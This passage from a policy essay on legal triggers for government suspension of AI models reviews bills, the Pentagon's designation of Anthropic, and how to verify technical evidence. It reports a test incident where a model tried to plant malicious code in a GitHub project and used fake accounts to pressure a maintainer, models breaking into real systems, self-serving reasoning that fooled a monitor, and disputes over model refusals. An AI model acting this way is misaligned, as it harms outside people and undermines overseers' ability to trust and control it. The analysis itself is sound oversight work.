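| FRONTIER Act | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order | In two House committees |
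| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | A federal court, when Commerce petitions it | The court decides before a model is blocked | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |
| UK amendment | An AI system creates a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life | Secretary of State | High Court | No government approval when reported in May 2026 |
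| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A recall is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU courts | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is the most carefully drafted of the American bills. It covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could apply to a model like the one OpenAI had not released. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several listed ways, including helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. Witnesses could give evidence on each of these.

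The bill defines "imminent" too loosely. It describes an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present today even if the catastrophe is ten years away. Read literally, this makes any model that meets the definition of catastrophic risk an imminent one too. A better definition would specify how soon the harm must be likely to happen.

The definition also excludes dangers from information that is already public, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). This exclusion would not have helped Anthropic, whose main defence of Fable was that other companies' models could find the same flaws. However, the bill separately counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that a rival's public model made the same help publicly available.

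The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and until a final order follows, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. The provisional order can last up to 45 days. The Fable episode took 18, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without any judge looking at the evidence. The company would get a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has the burden of proof, but the Secretary could choose the officer who conducts it. A court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

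The bill would make this power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This safeguard is valuable, but whether it applies depends on the reason for the order. A future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that the exclusive procedure does not apply. The company would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

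LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The main objection so far is that the bill would override state laws on several subjects. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards, and Trahan has proposed keeping the more protective state laws. No revised text had followed by late November.

Anthropic's draft goes furthest in letting a court check the facts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no agency or official other than the Commerce Department could suspend a model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which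 would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The regulation in *Liversidge* needed similar wording. A court that owes the department no deference can hear from the person who recorded a test and ask to see the original files before the order does any damage.

Safety advocates dislike the draft for much the same reason. Hashim argues that it may make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing requires it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. That defect is easy to fix. Having to go to court first is a harder problem, because a judge needs time to understand the evidence and an attack may take only hours.

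The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's earlier position. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that government should be able to "block or deter" models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, without mentioning imminence. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

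Six weeks later, Dario Amodei published his own outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The waiting period makes a good trigger because a court can check it by comparing dates, once the law has defined "much stronger". The law would also have to define "risky" training, as it would "catastrophic risk". The essay is preliminary and has no statutory text, and an objection to its predecessor applies to it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked in September whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted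 that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

The British amendment has the vaguest trigger, "catastrophic risk", which could describe a model that is attacking hospitals or one that might be able to in a few years. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a campaign group that supports the amendment, says it would also help where the government "has reason to believe" that someone is developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The government could then intervene much earlier, on grounds that would be hard to prove or disprove. However, data-centre operators would receive notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, told TechRound that a shutdown power should be a last resort, because by that stage people have already missed the warning signs.

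The EU law proceeds in steps. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the Union. The alert must give facts and reasons, and it allows the Commission to investigate. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a danger if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The same article lets the Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but oddly the only test for a recall is that the request be "necessary and appropriate", so the more drastic measure has the looser trigger. A developer that refuses can face a heavy fine. These steps make it hard to act on a single forged transcript, but they would also be slow in a real emergency.

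### Why a takeover needs its own trigger

None of these American bills expressly allows the government to run a laboratory, and a president who tried to do so without such a law would face the precedent of the 1952 steel mill seizure. That April, just before a national strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. The company presidents stayed and ran the mills for the government.

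In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman because Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 had considered and rejected seizure as a way to deal with strikes. The majority did not need to find that the emergency was false. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

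The wording of a suspension power therefore matters for takeovers too. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary only suspend or restrict a model. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary order a company to take "action proportionate" to the incident, which "may include" a shutdown. An official could argue that this also covers handing over the weights. A court might well refuse to read the law that broadly, but the drafter can prevent the argument by including a complete list of the actions the Secretary may order.

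If a legislature wants a takeover power, its trigger should be limited to problems that suspending the model wouldn't fix. The developer might have refused a valid order to suspend the model. It might be unable to obey because intruders, or the model itself, control its systems. Or thieves might be copying the weights faster than the company can stop them. Witnesses from outside the ministry could testify about each of these. If Northlake switched its model off within an hour and its security held, the ministry would have no grounds to take over, however dangerous the model was. The law could also forbid officials to do anything with the model except secure it, which would remove much of the temptation to misuse the power.

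### One vague trigger, redrafted

Suppose a bill lets a minister suspend a model "if satisfied that it poses a catastrophic risk to national security". The company can challenge almost nothing in that sentence except the minister's honesty. A drafter could replace it with six conditions, all of which must be true:

1. **Event.** On a date given in the order, the model did a specified thing, either in the outside world or in a test that an independent re-run has confirmed. (An independent re-run is a repeat by people who do not answer to whoever made the first claim.)
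2. **Attribution.** The model's own actions, or help from it that users could not get from other public tools, made a material difference to what happened.
3. **Severity.** If the same thing happened again on the scale that the minister fears, it would probably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
4. **Imminence.** That harm is likely within 30 days if the model stays available.
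5. **No lesser measure.** No restriction on particular users, features or rates of use would prevent the harm.
6. **No provocation.** Nobody acting for the state staged or induced the event in order to satisfy these conditions.

The clause would end by requiring the court to decide for itself whether the event happened, whether the model was responsible and whether officials provoked it. On severity, imminence and lesser measures, the court would decide whether the minister's forecast was reasonable given the facts it had found. The numbers are open to argument, but a court can check any number more easily than a word like "catastrophic".

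In the Fable case, these conditions would have split the dispute over "seriousness" into several narrower ones. Amazon's report would have been evidence of the event. Anthropic's claim that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit would have been evidence about attribution, and a neutral party could have repeated the comparison. Officials would have had to explain how a handful of known, minor flaws could lead to harm on the required scale, and why they could not begin with the list of Mythos users they had already approved.

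More conditions also make a justified order harder to defend. If the government had a 90% chance of proving each of the six, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 53% chance of proving them all. The actual chance would be higher because the conditions overlap. For example, the government may be able to use the same logs to prove both the event and the model's part in it. The independent re-run is the condition most likely to cause delay, so a drafter could let an order start without it but require it before the order continues.

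The condition on provocation has a precedent in international law. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. That rule is too broad to copy exactly, because the minister must still be able to shut down a model that a government tester let escape by accident. The condition therefore applies only to people who meant to create a case for an order. If officials released the model deliberately and it is now attacking hospitals, refusing any order would leave patients to suffer for what the officials did. The law could deny the minister the power in that case but let a court order the shutdown, on evidence from the hospitals.

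## Recording the reasons before the order, and the signs of pretext

The law should make a minister write down, before signing an order to suspend a model, which facts meet which condition for suspension. A minister who has already suspended a model can usually find something that seems to meet the conditions, because staff can repeat a test until the model fails it and lawyers can search old reports for anything alarming. A court can compare reasons recorded beforehand with the evidence that officials held at the time and with what they did next.

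American courts already disregard reasons that an agency's lawyers think of after the agency has acted, a rule the Supreme Court set in *SEC v Chenery* (1943). Congress gives a power to an official, and nobody entitled to use that power has weighed a reason that only the lawyers thought of. People also treat evidence differently once they have acted, because a minister who has announced an order needs it to have been right, while one who has not yet signed it can still change course.

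Under this rule, a court may have to cancel a justified order because an official explained it badly, which could be disastrous if the model really is dangerous. American law limits the damage by letting the government make a new decision based on better reasons. An emergency statute should explicitly allow this on the same day, with the new order running from the date it is issued.

### What the census and asylum cases allow

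An official can also record a false reason before giving the order. In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, and its letter of December 2017 was in the file. But Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office in early 2017. His staff had tried without success to get a request from Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts before they turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers.

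In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the decision back by five votes to four. The majority thought Ross could lawfully add the question and had reasonable grounds in the evidence, but rejected a "contrived" reason because agencies must "offer genuine justifications for important decisions". With the forms due at the printer, the government dropped the question.

The Justice Department's letter came three months before Ross's decision, so a rule that supporting papers must predate the order would not have exposed the pretext. Emails exposed it by showing who had first wanted the question and who had asked whom for the letter.

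Under *Biden v Texas* (2022), an official's prior preference is not enough to make a decision pretextual. The case concerned a programme that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico. The Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, ended it in June 2021, lost in a district court that found his explanation inadequate, and ended it again in October with a much fuller one. Texas and Missouri argued that he had made up his mind long before and that the second explanation was for show. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that the census ruling had depended on an "accumulation of unusual circumstances", not just a closed mind. So a minister who has always favoured strict control of AI can still give a valid order, but picking a company first and then sending staff to find a reason would be much closer to what Ross did in the census case.

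### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next few days went as follows:

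- **27 February.** At 3:47 p.m. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. "This decision is final," he wrote.
- **2 March.** Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, produced a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk.
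- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received notice of it, without the memo.

Hegseth had used two statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It challenged his use of 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the procurement law about an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, in the federal trial court in San Francisco. The other statute was 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress requires all challenges under that law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

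### The signs that Judge Lin relied on

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the San Francisco case on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the designation broke the statute, punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and probably had a pretextual justification. Her order is useful to a drafter because it sets out the evidence of pretext piece by piece.

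Lin began with the dates. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the justification on the Monday. Every other supporting document came from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit, except a contractor's preliminary report of 26 February. That report came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Before that week, nobody in the department had recorded any supply chain concern about Anthropic. The department had given it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government cited *Biden v Texas* to argue that Hegseth was entitled to a preference, but Lin replied that Mayorkas had taken six weeks over his second decision, whereas Michael had taken one business day.

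The reasons also changed. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and he repeated this in a sworn declaration on 17 March. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems. A second declaration, a week later, omitted the claim and covered only the risk in future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might poison a new version, and that its access to a running model "is not DoW's true concern". Although a department deserves some credit for dropping a claim that proves wrong, this claim had been the main danger in the memo, and the designation stayed in place without it.

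Michael should not have written the assessment. The department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael was the official negotiating the disputed contract with Amodei. He said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risk assessments, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulations or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. He probably knew more about Anthropic than anyone else in the building, but he was also judging a company that had just refused him.

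The statute allows a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and the Secretary must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent identical letters to six committee recipients declaring that no such measures were available, without discussing any. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with that. Government lawyers later argued that this would not deal with Anthropic's work as a subcontractor, which might have been a good reason but was not in Michael's memo.

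Officials meanwhile kept working with the company they had called a threat. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use it. Hegseth's alternative threat, to use the Defense Production Act, was also inconsistent with the determination, because it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The email could be innocent, since a signed contract might have removed the danger. It is harder to explain why agencies would want a new model from a company suspected of sabotage.

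Michael's email was not in the official record. Judges normally consider only that record, but they can look outside it when they already have evidence of bad faith. Lin admitted the email on that basis and said she would have reached the same result without it.

Two more facts mattered to her finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity reached far beyond military systems, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Michael also wrote in the risk assessment that Anthropic's public criticism, which he called its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", had helped raise the risk. Such criticism has no obvious connection with whether a supplier will tamper with its software.

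None of these signs would prove much alone. Officials often write up a decision late, and a reorganisation can leave a regulation out of date. But one honest explanation for all of them is hard to find. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, disagrees with the outcome, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer filed a brief for the government in the parallel case, where that argument was much more successful.

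### The D.C. Circuit upholds the parallel designation

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work that government users requested, and a recent dispute about a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

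Lin had considered the same incidents and given them little weight. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military dispute, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about one use of Claude, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic's choices might leave the military with a model that declined to work, even if neither incident suggested sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

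The majority inferred Hegseth's motive from the timeline. According to the passage in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still given it a large contract in July 2025. In January Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after he finally rejected the contract term. The majority concluded that the refusal, not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion. They gave little weight to Hegseth's insults on X, which they thought were mostly about the refusal.

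The timeline does not settle the question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Government lawyers had also told Lin that the department feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which she took as a concession that accepting the term would not have saved Anthropic. Once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit left Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

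The 2018 Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before the Secretary decides, though he can delay both for an urgent national security interest. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, 16 days after its date. It then responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority held that any mistake about urgency was harmless, meaning it made no difference to the outcome. They reasoned that a company that had already failed to change the Secretary's mind "can no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier hearing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

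This is sensible if the official who hears the late objection has an open mind. Hegseth had said publicly in February that his decision was final. If his refusal in June proves that a hearing in February would have been useless, any official can skip the hearing, hold it later and say no. Lin was stricter about the failures in her case, which were the missing discussion of lesser measures and the assessment by the wrong official. She held that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. She thought even a Secretary as committed as Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

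### How two definitions produced two results

| Point | § 3252, before Judge Lin | § 4713, before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
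| Whether open limits on use can qualify | No, because the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, because the supplier's motive is irrelevant |
| Lesser measures | Hegseth recited the words without any analysis | Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow review of every use |
| Procedural failures | Not harmless | Harmless, if there were any |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

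The majority gave the wider words their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

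Under § 3252 the department needed a threat of sabotage. It had almost no evidence of one, so the sabotage claim looked like a pretext for acting on the contract dispute. Under § 4713, as the majority read it, the contract dispute was itself a lawful reason, so Hegseth had no need to hide it. An official needs a pretext only when the law does not accept the real reason. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, so the rulings are compatible on that point, although they conflict on why the government acted. Drafters should not expect a good record to make up for a loose trigger.

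CCIA reports that Henderson used the same methods of interpretation and the law's history, and concluded that § 4713 was also about deception. "Manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as something similarly underhand. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She also pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. She did not rule on the free speech claim because she had already decided that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

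Henderson has the better argument on the text, because the majority's reading would treat as a national security threat almost any supplier that limits how its product works. But the majority is right that a commander can't safely depend on software that may refuse an order, whatever the supplier's reasons. The department could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier, as Lin emphasised it was free to do.

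On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the exclusion has stayed in force because the court refused in April to suspend it, citing an active military conflict.

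### What the record must hold

The signs of pretext that Lin found can be turned into a list of things officials must write down. Before an emergency order takes effect, its record should contain:

1. The time of signing, the name of whoever first proposed acting against this company, the date of that proposal, and who asked for each supporting document.
2. The facts that meet each condition of the trigger, with the original evidence attached and not just a summary.
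3. The evidence against the order, including tests that failed to show the danger, and a note of anything that staff had no time to check.
4. Every reason for the order. The government may not defend it in court on any other.
5. Each lesser measure that officials considered and why it would fail. For an AI model these should include limiting rates of use, removing a feature and suspending only some users.
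6. Other models known to have the same capability, and why the order leaves them alone.
7. The government's dealings with the company over the past year, including contracts, negotiations and public quarrels, and any contact with its competitors about the order.
8. Written objections from officials who took part.

In a real emergency the first version might be only three pages long, but it would have to include the reasons. The comparison with other models, the history of dealings and the written objections could follow within 48 hours, because they mostly concern things that have already happened. This requirement would have been reasonable in June, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave a reason about foreign military intelligence in his export-control letter to Anthropic and his colleagues gave other reasons.

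A court also needs to know that nobody changed the file afterwards. Officials can compute a hash of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one letter, and send it to the court's clerk before the order takes effect. The clerk would not need to see the file, so nothing secret would leave the ministry. A judge could later use the code to confirm that the file was the same, but not that its contents were true.

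The statute must also specify what happens if the record is missing, or the D.C. Circuit's approach to harmless error could make these requirements optional. One sentence would be enough: "An order made without the required record has no effect, and a later hearing does not cure the defect." The government could still issue a new order as soon as it had recorded its reasons.

### Who signs and who may not

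Three people should sign the file, each for a different part. The minister signs for the decision and the reasons. A technical assessor from outside the ministry signs for what the model did and can do. A records officer certifies that the file is complete and that its documents existed at the stated times. Each should face prosecution for knowingly signing something false.

It may be hard to find an assessor who is independent enough. Commerce's export-control bureau and its AI testing centre both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so the centre could not fill this role for a Commerce order. A scientist from an Energy Department national laboratory might be able to. But all of them work for the same president, which is one reason the court still has to check the facts.

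The law should bar four groups from signing or writing the assessment:

- anyone who has negotiated with the company or a competitor in the past year
- anyone who has a financial interest in either, or has recently worked for one
- anyone who supplied the main evidence
- anyone who has already announced what the decision on this company will be

The first rule would have excluded Michael, but he could still have given the assessor a signed statement about the negotiations. The rule about announcements should cover statements about a particular company, not general opinions about AI, because *Biden v Texas* allows officials to hold such opinions.

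The remedy is less clear when the minister is the one who spoke too soon. Treating the announcement itself as the order is better than passing the decision to a deputy, since a deputy who wants to keep the job will probably sign. Several federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of the posts, before Michael had written anything, yet Lin called it a close question whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was a final decision that a court could review. A statute could settle this by making an announcement count as an order once a minister uses it to tell anyone to stop using or supplying a model. The announcement would have no effect without a record, so ministers would have good reason to wait until the record was ready.

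Under these rules, the intelligence under secretary or an outside assessor would have had to ask whether Anthropic could switch off a model running on military systems. Anthropic's answer would have removed the main danger in the memo before anyone signed it. Hegseth might still have dropped Anthropic as a supplier, and he could probably still have excluded it under § 4713 as the D.C. Circuit reads it. But he would have had to state openly that the contract was his reason.

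### Whether officials will just write better cover stories

The defendants before Lin were unusually candid. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "ideology" in public, and Michael cited the company's press statements in a risk assessment. The next official with a grudge will ask a lawyer to remove such remarks, and a published list of what judges look for will make that easier.

Governments learn from losing in court. Courts blocked the first version of President Trump's travel ban in 2017. The third version followed a worldwide review by several agencies, and the Supreme Court relied on that review when it upheld the ban. The policy had also changed, since Iraq and Sudan were no longer on the list and officials could grant exceptions, but critics saw the same policy with better paperwork. A judge often cannot tell whether an official has reconsidered a decision or only written a longer justification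 for it, and Mayorkas's second memo raises the same difficulty.

Better wording would not remove most of the signs in the Pentagon case, however. An editor can delete an insult but cannot easily change the date the minister announced the result, or who negotiated the contract. A cover story also has to match what officials do, which can be difficult. If Hegseth had wanted people to believe that Anthropic was a saboteur, he would have had to remove Claude at once, but his announcement kept it in service for up to six months. And a technical claim in a signed record gives the company something definite to disprove. Michael's claim about switching Claude off mid-operation held up for only a week after he swore to it.

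Requiring more signatures also makes lying riskier, because the minister needs an assessor and a records officer to go along with it, and either could later tell a court. Officials will probably respond by discussing their real reasons by telephone or in messages that delete themselves. A duty to record who first proposed the order does not prevent this, but it means that anyone hiding that person's identity has to sign a false statement instead of just leaving the name out.

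The hardest case is a minister who acts from a bad motive but gives a true reason. Northlake's model can break into water plants, and the minister also wants revenge for the founder's political donations. Every line about Northlake in the record could be accurate. Only the entry on comparable models is likely to be a problem for the minister, because three competitors' models can do the same. The minister would have to leave them out, which the assessor would notice, invent a difference that Northlake's engineers could test, or suspend all four. If all four models are dangerous enough to meet the trigger, suspending them protects the water plants, and the minister's grudge no longer decides who gets an order.

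## Checking that technical evidence is real

Three officials can sign a complete record and deposit its hash with a court even if the transcript in it is forged. Their signatures make them accountable, but a reviewer still needs a way to check whether the model did what the record describes.

Suppose the ministry now accuses Northlake's model of a real attack. It alleges that at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday the model got into the control system of a working water plant and changed the chlorine dose. Six kinds of evidence could support or undermine that claim.

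| Evidence | Who controls it | How falsity could show | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: times, accounts and commands | The developer or its cloud company | Gaps, or times that disagree with the plant's own logs | Hashes that the server sends outside the company every hour |
| Model transcripts: instructions, reasoning and actions | Whoever ran the model | Actions that no server logged | The complete original file, hashed as soon as the run ends |
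| Test results | The testers | Missing runs, or a very different rate when others repeat the test | A written plan that predates the test, and a copy of every run |
| Network traces: which machines exchanged data, and how much | Internet providers, cloud companies and the victim | Traffic that left one machine but never reached the other | Copies from at least two operators |
| Identity of the model version | The developer | A hash that differs from the one on file | A copy of the model that a neutral keeper already holds |
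| Witness accounts | The witness and the interviewer | Conflicts with timed records, or the same odd phrase in several statements | Early, separate, sworn statements that explain how each witness knows |

### Records that strangers hold

A forger's main difficulty is that unconnected people hold records of the same event. If Northlake's model attacked the plant, the company's servers sent commands at about 2 a.m., the plant's firewall received them, and an internet provider carried a similar amount of data between the two. A contractor could edit the transcript but not the provider's records of that traffic.

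A real incident in July 2026 left traces of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given several models a hacking exercise with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project on GitHub, and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This left traces in AISI's transcripts and on GitHub, and the maintainer could have testified about it. Somebody inventing such an incident would have had to fake all of this evidence and keep it consistent.

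People who search files in a hurry can draw the wrong conclusions even when the files are genuine. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. An AI agent carried out the search and missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. So when a company or ministry announces that it has checked the logs and found nothing, a reviewer should ask which logs it checked and how.

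Even an authentic transcript can mislead, because it usually includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written. In September the company withdrew that explanation. The models had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and Anthropic concluded that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. It also found that some of its monitoring software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the software treated the model's written claim that nothing was real as true. Nobody had tampered with these transcripts, but the model's explanations in them were still unreliable. A court can give real weight to the commands in a transcript, which other records can confirm, but much less to the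 model's explanation of them.

Counts need the same care. AISI reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts, including some against real people. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine runs out of 43. A minister could use these figures to cite an attack rate of either 8% or 21% without inventing anything. An emergency order should define a dangerous run, name the model and give the total number of attempts.

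### Hashes, append-only logs and escrow

A hash fixes a file in time through three steps:

1. When the 2 a.m. session ends, Northlake's server puts the session file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
2. The server immediately sends the 64 characters to somebody outside the company, such as the court's clerk, who notes when they arrived. This deposit is essential, because anyone who alters a file can easily compute a new hash for it.
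3. Months later, an expert hashes the file that the ministry or the company offers in court. If the characters match the clerk's copy, nobody has changed the file since the clerk received the hash.

An append-only log extends this to a whole series of records. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The forger can repair entry 41, but that changes its hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every entry up to the present. Northlake could still rewrite its own log this way if nobody else had a copy. But if it sends the newest hash to the clerk every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last deposit. The same method exposes deleted entries.

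Escrow preserves the model itself. Before releasing a model, Northlake would encrypt its weights, deposit them with a neutral keeper and give the court their hash. The court and the keeper could each hold part of the key, so that neither could use the model alone. After an incident, independent testers would receive a copy, check its hash and run it. The company has to deposit the model before any dispute, since a company under suspicion could otherwise hand over a less dangerous one.

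The escrow deposit should contain the model's safeguards, standing instructions and any tool settings as well as its weights, because testers with only the weights could not tell Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The main drawback of escrow is that it creates another copy of a dangerous model that thieves could steal, so the keeper should store it offline.

None of these methods can show that a record was true in the first place. If the contractor alters the transcript at 3 p.m. and the ministry hashes it at 4 p.m., the hash will match the altered version. An append-only log cannot reveal an event that nobody entered, and an escrowed model does not prove that Northlake was running that version at 2 a.m. A forger has the best opportunity between the event and the first hash, so the machine that creates a record should hash it automatically within seconds. For anything that existed before the first hash,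 investigators need a chain of custody, a documented history of who held the file and whether anyone changed it.

### Attestable audits

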